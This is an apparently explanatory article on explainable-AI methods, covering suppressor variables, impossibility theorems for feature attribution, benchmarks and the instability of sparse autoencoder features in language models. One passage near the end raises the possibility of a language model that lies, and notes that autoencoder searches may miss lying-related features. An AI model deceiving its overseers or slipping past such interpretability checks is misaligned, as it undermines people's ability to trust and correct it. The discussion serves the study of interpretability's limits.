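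A doctor who diagnoses the disease whenever blood pressure is above average is right 84% of the time. Age alone is useless, because the disease is equally common at every age. But the best possible rule uses both features. It diagnoses the disease when this score is positive:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 0.8x₂

The score equals y plus the leftover noise η₁ − 0.8η₂, whose variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.6 instead of 1, and the rule is right 95% of the time.

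A young patient has blood pressure x₁ = −0.2 and age x₂ = −1.5. The average reading at her age is −1.2, and hers is 1.0 above that, so her score is 1.0 and the model diagnoses the disease. A doctor looking only at the reading would call her healthy, because it is slightly below the overall average.

In another example by Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = y − x₂, with x₂ again independent of y. The model x₁ + x₂ needs x₂ as an input to recover y exactly, but its output is independent of x₂. If y = 1 and x₂ = 3, then x₁ = −2 and the output is 1. If x₂ were 4, x₁ would be −3 and the output would still be 1.

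A linear model's weights are a poor guide to which features carry the information. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that the weights depend largely on the noise the model has to cancel. Suppose x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, where ε is noise. The weights that recover y are (1, −1). If the features were swapped, with x₁ = ε and x₂ = y + ε, the weights would be (−1, 1). The sizes are the same, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which feature is informative.

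### Which methods give importance to suppressors

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved that many popular methods assign importance to features like age. They wrote down the best classifier for the blood pressure problem, allowing any correlation and any amount of noise in each feature. They then derived each explanation method's formula for x₂ and checked whether it was zero. The table applies several of these methods to the young patient.

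| Method | Blood pressure | Age | What the numbers mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −0.8 | Effect of a small change in each feature |
| Integrated gradients, marginal Shapley values | −0.2 | 1.2 | Share of her score, compared with the average patient |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.6 | The same, with missing features filled in from similar patients |
| Closest counterfactual | −0.61 | +0.49 | Smallest change that brings her score to the cut-off |

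A doctor who saw attributions of 1.2 for a patient's age and −0.2 for her blood pressure might conclude that young people are prone to this disease and that her blood pressure is evidence against it. Both conclusions are false, although the attributions are correct and add up to her score.

LIME and LRP have the same problem. With Gaussian perturbations, LIME's coefficients for a linear model are approximately proportional to the model's weights, so age gets a non-zero value. LRP's basic rule multiplies each weight by the feature's value. Kindermans and colleagues point out that noise that cancels in the sum remains in the individual attributions. If x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, an input with y = 1 and ε = 3 gets attributions of 4 and −3. These add up to 1, but 3 of the 4 and all of the −3 come from the noise.

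The result for conditional Shapley values is more surprising, because they take the relationships between features into account. If age is the first feature added, the expected score stays at 0, as it should. But if blood pressure comes first, adding age raises the expected score from about −0.2 to 1.0. Age's average contribution over the two orders is 0.6. Conditional Shapley values therefore credit a feature that is informative only in combination with another.

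Ignoring low-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can rank above an informative feature. Wilming and colleagues give a case in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's. That ranking depends on the features' units, like any ranking by gradient. The attributions, 1.2 for the suppressor and −0.2 for the informative feature, don't depend on the units and also rank the suppressor first.

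### Why deletion tests reward the same mistake

Explanations that highlight age score well on deletion tests, because the blood pressure model does much worse without it. Replacing every patient's age with the average lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 84%. Shuffling ages between patients lowers it to 78%, because the model then corrects each reading for another patient's age, which adds noise. The best model retrained without age is also 84% accurate. An explanation that gives age no importance would look unfaithful in all three tests.

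A deletion test can even rank a suppressor above an informative feature. Suppose a blood test gives x₃ = 0.5y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. On its own, it would classify 69% of patients correctly. The best model with all three features classifies 95.9% correctly. Setting the blood test to its average lowers this to 95.2%, while setting age to its average lowers it to 85.8%. The deletion test therefore gives a better score to an explanation that ranks age above the blood test, although age alone contains no information about who has the disease.

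These results accurately measure which features the model depends on. They mislead when researchers take them as evidence that the highlighted features are related to the target. Wilming and colleagues therefore object to using faithfulness as a substitute for correctness, and suggest treating deletion scores as another explanation method with the same weakness.

### Benchmarks with known class-related features

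The proofs cover a model with two features. To test more methods on larger problems, researchers have built images in which they know which pixels are related to the label.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label affected a patch in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A strong source of noise affected both upper corners, so the upper right was useful only for cancelling noise in the upper left. They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

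They scored each explanation by the chance that it ranked a class-related pixel above an unrelated one, so random rankings score 0.5. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time, levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while a few methods designed to take the training data into account came close to 1. In one dataset they show, permutation importance and LRP gave much more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the signal was free of the main source of noise.

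*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to neural networks and non-linear tasks. The images showed Tetris-like T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels. In one task, the shapes varied in position and rotation. In another, every image contained both shapes. One class had both lighter or both darker than the background, and the other had one of each. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so a model can use the background around a shape to estimate the noise inside it.

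The researchers tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model, all about 80% accurate or better. For comparison, they scored random maps, the image itself and two edge detectors, none of which use the model. Popular methods often did not do significantly better than these baselines. With smoothed backgrounds, one edge detector beat nearly every explanation method when the shapes moved or when both shapes were present. Most methods also did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, as one would expect if suppressors were misleading them.

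The edge detector's win calls for some caution because the researchers had to make the signal for the moving shapes strong enough for the models to learn the task, which also made the shapes easy to see. An edge detector would do worse if the relevant object were faint. Haufe and colleagues do cite a 2026 experiment in which attributions depended more on how conspicuous a feature was than on whether it was informative.

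A model may also not have used every pixel in a shape. If it needed only one corner, an explanation that highlighted just that corner would be right. One of the scores that Clark and colleagues used allows for this by measuring the share of attribution that falls inside the shapes, without requiring it to cover them. But attribution outside the shapes lowers that score even when the model uses the background to cancel noise, so an explanation that matches the model can still score low.

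### Is the method wrong, or the reader?

Users take high importance as a sign that a feature is related to the target, but popular methods also give high importance to unrelated features, so this reading is unsafe. Haufe and colleagues call the guarantee these methods lack the statistical association property. A method has this property if any feature it marks as important has a statistical association with the target.

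They argue that the failure undermines three common uses of explanations:

- **Validating a model.** A radiologist might reject a good model because it highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, when the model only uses that tissue to correct the rest of the image.
- **Discovering causes.** Researchers often read a brain region that predicts a disease as a correlate or even a cause, but the region may only help to remove noise from another one.
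- **Choosing interventions.** A counterfactual can recommend changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the outcome itself.

A statistical association also isn't enough to justify an intervention. If the disease raises blood pressure, a drug that lowers blood pressure could change the model's diagnosis without curing the patient. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues call their property necessary but not sufficient.

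The proofs establish the second premise, but the first is less secure. Wilming and colleagues say only that they believe people usually make this assumption, and their experiments don't involve any users. The survey of 34 researchers and practitioners described earlier gives that premise some support, since understanding patterns in data was one of their two leading goals. However, the survey had no questions about how they interpreted attributions to particular features.

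#### The model does use the suppressor

A defender of these methods can reply that the blood pressure model does use age, so the attribution is correct and only the reader is mistaken. If a clerk recorded the young patient's age as average, her score would fall from 1.0 to −0.2 and the model would classify her as healthy, so she has good reason to want an explanation that mentions age.

A developer also has good reason to want age included in the explanation, because leaving it out would hide a weakness in the model. In a hospital where blood pressure didn't vary with age, perhaps because older patients took medication for it, the model's correction for age would only add noise. Its accuracy would fall to 78%, below the 84% of a rule that ignores age.

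Although age is unrelated to the disease among patients in general, it helps predict the disease once the doctor knows a patient's blood pressure. Among patients with a reading of −0.2, the disease affects about 25% of those of average age but more than 99% of those as young as this patient.

Wilming and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish features that influence a model from features associated with the target, and they agree that blood pressure and age both influence the model. But they reply that users usually want to know which features are associated with the target, so importance should require that association.

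Haufe and colleagues add that it isn't clear what "using a feature" means. In the example where x₁ = y − x₂, the model takes x₂ as an input so that its output won't depend on x₂. In their hiring example, managers rate women one point lower than men who perform equally well. A model that adds a point to women's ratings would predict performance accurately and give equally good men and women the same score. An auditor who saw an attribution to sex might have that input removed, which would bring the managers' bias back.

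Both sides are right about different claims. If a rule forbids any use of sex as an input, the attribution correctly shows a violation. If the auditor wants to know whether equally qualified men and women get different scores, the attribution is misleading. The objection supports the claim that the attribution is faithful to the model, but not the conclusions about bias, disease or treatment that people draw from it.

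The people who develop explanation methods sometimes encourage these conclusions. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a doctor could use the symptoms LIME highlights to decide whether to trust a flu diagnosis. Haufe and colleagues point out that the LIME paper doesn't define which symptoms would be correct to highlight. They call for researchers to define such problems formally before designing methods to solve them.

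#### Features that matter only in combination

The proposed criterion can also mislead, by excluding features that matter only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs independently in half the population. Half of the people with the first variant have the disease, and so do half of the people without the variant. The same is true of the second variant. Neither variant alone is statistically associated with the disease, although together they determine it completely. A method with the statistical association property would have to mark both as unimportant.

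This is awkward because Haufe and colleagues list discovering such genetic interactions as one purpose of explanation. The benchmark by Clark and colleagues has the same problem in its task with two shapes. Any single pixel in a shape is as likely to be lighter as darker under either label, so on its own it has no association with the label. The benchmark counts it as important because of how the researchers constructed the images. They say this agrees with the statistical definition, but that is true only if one considers the pixels jointly.

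The criterion could be extended to groups of features, but blood pressure and age together are also associated with the disease, so an extended criterion would need another way to distinguish age from the gene variants. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that non-linear problems need a better definition.

### Simple models have the same problem

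Even a model that people can read directly, a common remedy for unreliable explanations, can mislead them about the data. The blood pressure model is about as simple as a model can be, yet its weights of 1 and −0.8 mislead the reader. Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A linear model uses a weight for sex to subtract the normal level for each sex. A clinician who sees this non-zero weight may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

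Using fewer features helps only because the reader has fewer weights to interpret. A model with two features can still contain a suppressor, and removing the suppressor would make the model less accurate. Haufe and colleagues report similar problems with generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. In the blood pressure model, the curve for age would slope downwards, as though the risk of disease fell with age.

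Readable models still have the advantage that nobody needs to estimate what they compute. The doctor can see that the score subtracts 0.8 for each unit of age, but not why, because the reason depends on how age, blood pressure and the disease are related in the data. If the features were independent, the same weight would mean that older people were less likely to have the disease.

### Methods that reject suppressors

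Some methods do give the suppressor zero in the blood pressure problem. The simplest is Pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

For blood pressure, this is 2 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.36. For age, it is 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, because the model has removed the effect of age from its output. Wilming and colleagues found that a few other methods also give age zero, including FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with one feature. They attribute this to the methods' use of the training data, but that can't be the whole reason, since conditional Shapley values use it too.

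Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both learn from data, for each unit, the direction in which the unit's input varies with its output. When passing the signal back through the network, PatternNet replaces the weights with these directions, while PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the weight multiplied by the matching part of the direction. In the example with weights (1, −1), the direction is (1, 0), so PatternAttribution gives (1, 0) and the suppressor gets zero. Kindermans and colleagues also found that in VGG16, a large image classifier, the learned directions captured more of the information in each unit's input than the unit's weights did. This suggests that cancelling noise is a large part of what such networks do.

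These methods did best in the linear benchmark, but their results were mixed in the non-linear one. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best when both shapes were present in fixed positions, and worse when the shapes moved. They seem to learn the signal's typical position, so they help little when it doesn't have one. Even in the linear benchmark, their maps for single images closely matched the average map and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. Haufe and colleagues report that two newer extensions, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, improve results on non-linear data and have the statistical association property under specified conditions.

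Pattern also has limits that follow from its definition. It gives the same values for every patient, so it can't explain why the young patient received her diagnosis. It gives both gene variants zero importance, even if the model predicts the disease perfectly from them. And it can give importance to features that the model ignores. In the earlier example, the lender records each applicant's income twice but uses only the declared figure. The tax record varies with the output exactly as the declared income does, so Pattern gives them equal importance.

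Pattern gives a suppressor zero importance only if the model has removed its effect completely. Suppose training produced weights of 1 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −0.8. The model would still be right about 93% of the time, but the covariance between age and its output would be 0.3, so Pattern would mark age as important. The covariance between age and the disease itself is zero, but it would be the same for every model, so using it instead would not explain this one.

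## What attributions provably cannot tell

Correctly calculated attributions can mislead people about the model as well as about the data. Suppose a lender scores applicants by how many credit accounts they hold. Model A adds 5 points per account. Model B adds 10 points for each of the first three accounts and subtracts 10 for each one after that. An applicant with four accounts gets 20 points from either model, so with a baseline of no accounts, her accounts have an attribution of 20 in both. But opening a fifth account would raise her score by 5 under model A and lower it by 10 under model B, so the attribution doesn't help her decide whether to open one.

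*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem affects every attribution method with two popular properties, completeness and linearity. SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

### Completeness and linearity

The earlier definition of completeness used a single baseline. With a random baseline input Z, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average baseline output:

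φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(Z)]

A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions, so af + bg gets a·φ(f) + b·φ(g). Linearity matters most here for models that add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). For these models, integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values give feature i the value fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline.

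Both properties are reasonable to want. Completeness makes the attributions account for the whole score, and linearity stops one part of an additive model from affecting the credit for another. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Explanations as hypothesis tests

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. She looks at the attributions and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

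sensitivity = the lowest chance of answering "yes", over all models for which "yes" is correct

specificity = the lowest chance of answering "no", over all models for which "no" is correct

Sensitivity and specificity here are worst-case values, whereas doctors usually use the words for averages. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whatever percentage she picks.

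The main theorem is that, for a complete and linear method, sensitivity plus specificity is at most 1 for every possible rule, even one that uses the attributions of all the features. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. A user can always raise her sensitivity by saying "yes" more often, but she loses at least as much specificity.

The theorem assumes that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the input, while at least some of the baseline lies further away. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave differently near the input and compensate elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues describe this second assumption as a moderate requirement that neural networks easily meet.

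### How two opposite models get the same attribution

Two models with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 illustrate the idea of the proof. The first is f(t) = t. The second, g, rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1.5 at t = 0.9, then falls linearly to 0.5 at t = 1.1, passing through 1 at t = 1.

| t | f(t) | g(t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
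| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

There is only one feature, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, which is 1 for both models. Yet raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises f by 0.1 and lowers g by 0.5.

Integrated gradients includes the stretch where g falls, but adds it to the stretch where g rises. The slope of g is 1.67 for the first 0.9 of the path and −5 for the last 0.1, so the attribution is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Shapley values with this baseline use only the outputs at 0 and 1, so the peak does not affect them.

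If a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "raising it helps" with probability p, she is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. Her sensitivity is therefore at most p and her specificity at most 1 − p, so they add up to at most 1.

We can't infer the model's behaviour near the input from the size or sign of the attribution either. If we change g so that it starts at 3 instead of 0, its attribution becomes −2, although g is unchanged near the input. By choosing the baseline output, we can give a function any attribution, whatever its behaviour near t = 1.

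Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If we add the term 0.6x₂ for savings to both models, an applicant with x₂ = 1 and a savings baseline of 0 gets attributions of (1, 0.6) from both, so she can't learn from them whether increasing the first feature would help her. Averaging over many baseline applicants doesn't remove the problem, because the average also depends on the model's outputs for people unlike her, which can change without affecting its behaviour near her.

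### Advice and spurious features

Advice on changing a decision, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, depends on behaviour that these attributions can fail to show. An applicant might open another credit account after seeing a large positive attribution for her accounts, or close one after seeing a negative attribution. Under model B, the applicant with four accounts should close one, which would raise her score from 20 to 30.

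The theorem also applies to the search for spurious features. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its cancer model responds to an X-ray's exposure setting, which should not matter. The baseline setting is 0 and the X-ray's setting is 1. One model ignores exposure, so exposure gets an attribution of 0. In a second model, exposure adds nothing to the risk score at settings 0 and 1, but adds 0.5 at 0.9 and subtracts 0.5 at 1.1. Exposure again gets an attribution of 0, although a small change in the setting would move the score by 0.5. An attribution of 0 therefore can't show that a model ignores exposure.

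Treating an attribution as evidence of local dependence can also produce false alarms. In the capped-income model, income had an attribution of 1 for an applicant on £40,000, but small changes in her income made no difference to her score.

The theorem is about the gap between a method's comparison with a baseline and the user's question, so it is no objection to using SHAP when the two coincide, as they do for some questions about spurious features. For example, suppose the baseline picture has no watermark, and the model adds the watermark's effect to the effects of everything else. A complete and linear method like SHAP then attributes to the watermark exactly the amount by which removing it would change the output.

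### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, because their proof shows that bad models exist but not how often training produces them. They plotted the share of correct "yes" answers against the share of false alarms as the user's cut-off varies. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients often stayed close to the diagonal line that guessing would produce.

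This result is better evidence about practice than the theorem, because nobody designed the trained models to defeat the methods. But the paper plots curves without a table of scores, so it gives no single figure for how far the methods fell short. The result also depends on the questions asked, since a method that predicts the effect of small changes poorly may still answer a question about the baseline correctly.

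### Querying the model directly

Someone with a specific question about a model can often answer it by running the model instead of using an attribution. To find out whether raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 helps, she computes the output at 1.1, which is 1.1 for f and 0.5 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, arguing that once the user has defined the task, repeated evaluations of the model can do better than many complex attribution methods.

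A user needs more queries when her question covers a whole range of changes. Suppose she wants to know whether any small change to an applicant's features would lower the applicant's score, and she tries n random changes. If a share q of the possible changes would lower it, she misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of finding one, she needs about 22 queries if q is 10%, 230 if it is 1%, and 23,000 if it is 0.01%.

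When q is 0.01%, raising the chance from 90% to 99% takes about 46,000 queries. A bank can run a small tabular model that many times in seconds, but doing so for a large model or for every applicant would take a lot of computation. Attributions also take computation, since exact Shapley values for 20 features involve 2²⁰ sets of features, or about a million.

Querying requires access to the model, which a rejected applicant rarely has. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an outside auditor, or a group of users, who don't trust a company's explanations. The auditor or users can collect decisions with their explanations and check whether these are consistent. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which can be very large when the model has many features. If each explanation applies only to a small region,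 the auditor may have no second case in that region to check it against.

Direct querying also can't show a developer what to test. If she has never thought of exposure settings, she won't test them. An attribution might lead her to suspect that they matter, and a few queries could then confirm or refute this.

### The worst-case objection

The theorem covers the worst models in a rich class, and attributions may be much more reliable for a user's own model. Suppose 95% of the models that a bank might train behave like f near a typical applicant and 5% behave like g. Someone who reads a positive attribution as "more is better" would be right 95% of the time. By the worst-case definitions, her rule would still have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, no better than a guess. The bank may reasonably care more about how often the rule is right than about the worst case.

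However, the 95% would have to come from somewhere other than the attribution, such as tests on similar models or a restriction built into the model. One such restriction is that the score never falls as income rises. This rules out g, so the applicant knows that earning more can't lower her score. She still doesn't know whether it would raise her score, which may already have reached a cap.

Reversals like the one in g are not unusual, as the credit accounts show. Blood pressure, body weight and the age of a car can all have a best range, with worse outcomes on either side. A neural network or a set of decision trees can learn such a pattern even if nobody intended it to. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where a feature's weight can be calculated from its attribution and its distance from the baseline.

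### The gradient exception

In the example, the gradient is 1 for f and −5 for g, so it correctly shows that a slightly higher t would raise f's output and lower g's. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the gradient can do better than guessing if the changes are small enough.

How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves. Suppose the gradient is 1 and the slope changes by at most 10 for each unit of the feature. Then increasing the feature by δ raises the output by at least δ − 5δ², which is positive for any δ between 0 and 0.2. Without a limit on the curvature, the gradient doesn't guarantee that the output rises for any particular δ.

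The gradient of the model t + 0.001·sin(10,000t) can be badly misleading. The model never differs from t by more than 0.001, so on any practical scale raising t raises the output. But its slope swings between −9 and 11. Where the slope is −9, judging by the gradient, raising t would sharply lower the output, although any increase of more than 0.001 would raise it.

Günther and colleagues turn this into a general theory of when an explanation adds information. They start from the set of models that the user considers possible and that give the output she has seen. The explanation narrows this set to the models that would also have produced that explanation. They call the explanation informative if the narrower set is less complex, using a measure called Rademacher complexity:

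R = E[ max over f in the set of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are random inputs and the σᵢ are random labels of +1 or −1. The measure is high if the set always contains a model that fits the random labels well.

For linear models, the output and gradient at one input determine the model, so the complexity falls to zero. If every differentiable model with outputs between −1 and 1 is possible, the gradient doesn't lower the complexity at all. The proof starts with the model that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny area around the explained input, so that it has the required gradient there. The area contains none of the other inputs, so the fit stays as good as before.

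The same pattern holds for other methods. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree can have only a few levels. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative for differentiable models in general, but informative if the model's output can change only so fast. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits, or supply explanations that hold over a stated region instead of at a single input.

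They go too far when they call explanations "meaningless" without this extra information. The loan applicant in Wachter and colleagues' example learned that she would have been accepted with an income of £45,000. Knowing the model's decision for one more input hardly affects the complexity of the set of possible models, but it may be exactly what she wanted to know. The complexity measure captures how much an explanation reveals about the model's behaviour in general, and many applicants want to know something narrower.

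### Useful advice and robust explanations

Researchers often want explanations to be robust, so that a small change in the input doesn't cause a large change in the explanation. For example, it seems fair that two nearly identical applicants should get similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that robustness can conflict with giving useful advice.

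An attribution is interpreted here as a direction in which to change the input. The user can move the input only a limited distance δ and wants to improve the outcome by some required amount. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if it always points towards a change that achieves this, whenever one exists. Any such change will do, and only the attribution's direction matters, not its length. The theorem is that, for any δ and almost any reasonable definition of success, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

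Their running example is a website that rejects a profile picture if the person doesn't stand out from the background. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, and let the contrast be x². Suppose the user can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the contrast by 0.5.

- If x is above 0.25, only lightening the background works, so the attribution must be positive.
- If x is below −0.25, only darkening the background works, so the attribution must be negative.
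- From −0.25 to 0.25, either change works.

An attribution that changes continuously from negative to positive must equal zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. At that point it indicates neither of the two good options. If it jumps instead, it indicates opposite options for two almost identical photographs.

SmoothGrad gives the attribution 2x for this model. It is robust, but it fails when the person and the background are equally bright. The researchers found the same failure with real photographs. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all returned flat maps that gave no useful direction, although a darker background would have been enough to get it accepted.

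Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always give useful advice when some is available, but a small change in the input can change the advice abruptly. Suppose a model accepts anyone whose x is at most −1 or at least 1. The nearest accepted value is 1 for someone at 0.01 and −1 for someone at −0.01, so two nearly identical people correctly get opposite advice.

Part of the case against integrated gradients depends on reading its attributions as directions for changing the input. Fokkema and colleagues use the function e^(−x²), which peaks at 0, and a baseline of 0. The attribution is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of the peak. Someone at x = 2 who wants a lower output should move right, but a negative attribution, read as a direction, means moving left. Integrated gradients is meant to measure how far the output has fallen from its baseline value, not to give directions.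 The example is a good warning against treating attributions as instructions, but it doesn't show a flaw in the calculation.

#### Ways around the conflict

The conflict disappears for some models. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactual is both useful and robust if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on the straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves smoothly as the rejected input changes. Linear models meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it.

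The instability affects more people than those exactly on a tie. In the example with cut-offs at −1 and 1, only x = 0 has two equally close options, but everyone near 0 has a close neighbour on the other side of 0 who gets the opposite advice.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before usefulness when the purpose is to help people change a decision. They also suggest returning all the useful directions instead of one. For the photograph, this means telling the user that he can make the background either lighter or darker. Another option is to explain the output in terms of a more abstract feature, such as the contrast in this example. Both seem better than combining two good answers in a single list of numbers.

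### Theorems about simplification and retraining

Related theorems from 2026 are narrower than their titles suggest. Li proves that an explanation simpler than the model can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if it looked accurate before. Suppose the explanation's average error on one type of applicant exceeds the model's by 0.5, while its overall error is within 0.01 of the model's. If the lender draws an extra 10% of its cases from that type, the explanation's error exceeds the model's by at least 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.04. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the proof works by moving to cases where the explanation does badly, so it doesn't show that such a shift is likely.

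*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable when the model is retrained. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up to the output.

The earlier example of a lender who records income twice illustrates the proof. Suppose retraining sometimes produces a model that relies mainly on the declared figure and sometimes one that relies mainly on the tax record. A stable ranking must be the same for all these models, so if it ranks one income above the other, it must be wrong for some of the models. If the two features play symmetrical roles, it would be wrong for half of them.

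Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie when the average doesn't separate two features. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified their main results, so an error in the logic is unlikely, but the check doesn't cover whether their assumptions about how models train match real software. They also misdescribe the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

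Averaging across models helps a researcher who wants to know which features predict default, since a ranking from one model could be an accident of training. It can't resolve the problem with f and g, where the model is fixed and its attribution is exact. It could even mislead an applicant whose lender uses only the model that relies on declared income. The two records would tie in the average, but a mistake in her declared income would change her score much more than the same mistake in her tax record.

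## Conflicting explanations of language models

Much research on explaining AI has moved on from feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model put 31% under methods that explain models in terms of human concepts, including sparse autoencoders; 19% under mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations; and 18% under feature attribution. The categories overlap, and the sorting is approximate.

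Researchers have shifted to newer methods partly because a list of important words shows little about what a language model did with them. The newer methods try to find concepts inside the model or the components that carry out a task, or they take the model's own stated reasons as the explanation. All of these methods can also give conflicting or false accounts of a model.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

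A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated subjects. A popular hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting an activation list x as a sum of its learned features:

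x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is how active the feature is, which is zero for most features. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where λ sets the penalty for using features. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and describe what they have in common.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the learned features are the ones the model uses. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always occur together, so that x = (1, 1). Using both directions adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum in the penalty. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them reproduces x equally well and adds only √2 ≈ 1.41, so training favours it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without further assumptions, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations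 can reliably separate features that always occur together.

#### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders find the same features each time they are trained. They trained two on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order, and only the random seed for their starting weights differed. The researchers paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction that writes it back.

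Autoencoders trained on a small model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders.

Many unshared features look meaningful. One seed produced a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the feature's description predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it under the other seed had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have seen the citation feature.

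The unmatched 70% of features aren't necessarily false. One autoencoder may split a concept that another keeps whole, and neither half may match the whole at the 0.7 threshold. The result is a bigger problem for claims about what a model lacks. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model to check that it would never lie. If a search finds no features related to lying, the autoencoder may have missed them.

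Autoencoders trained with the penalty above were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active features for each token. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that penalty-trained autoencoders shared more than 90% of their features between seeds, though those autoencoders were smaller. Longer training raised the overlap, and larger feature sets lowered it. Paulo and Belrose also mention earlier work that improved TopK autoencoders by training two at once and forcing them to align. This may produce better features, but agreement between the two autoencoders is no longer independent evidence for those features.

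#### Interpretable features from untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders applied to trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders applied to several random versions of those models. Some versions had random numbers in place of all the weights, some kept only the learned numbers that represent each token, and others were the models before training.

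For each autoencoder, a larger language model described 100 features from examples of text. It then used each description to judge whether new passages were marked in the places where the feature was active. The scores for these judgments were often similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. Only a control version scored near chance. It gave a token new random numbers each time the token occurred, so even the same word had no consistent representation.

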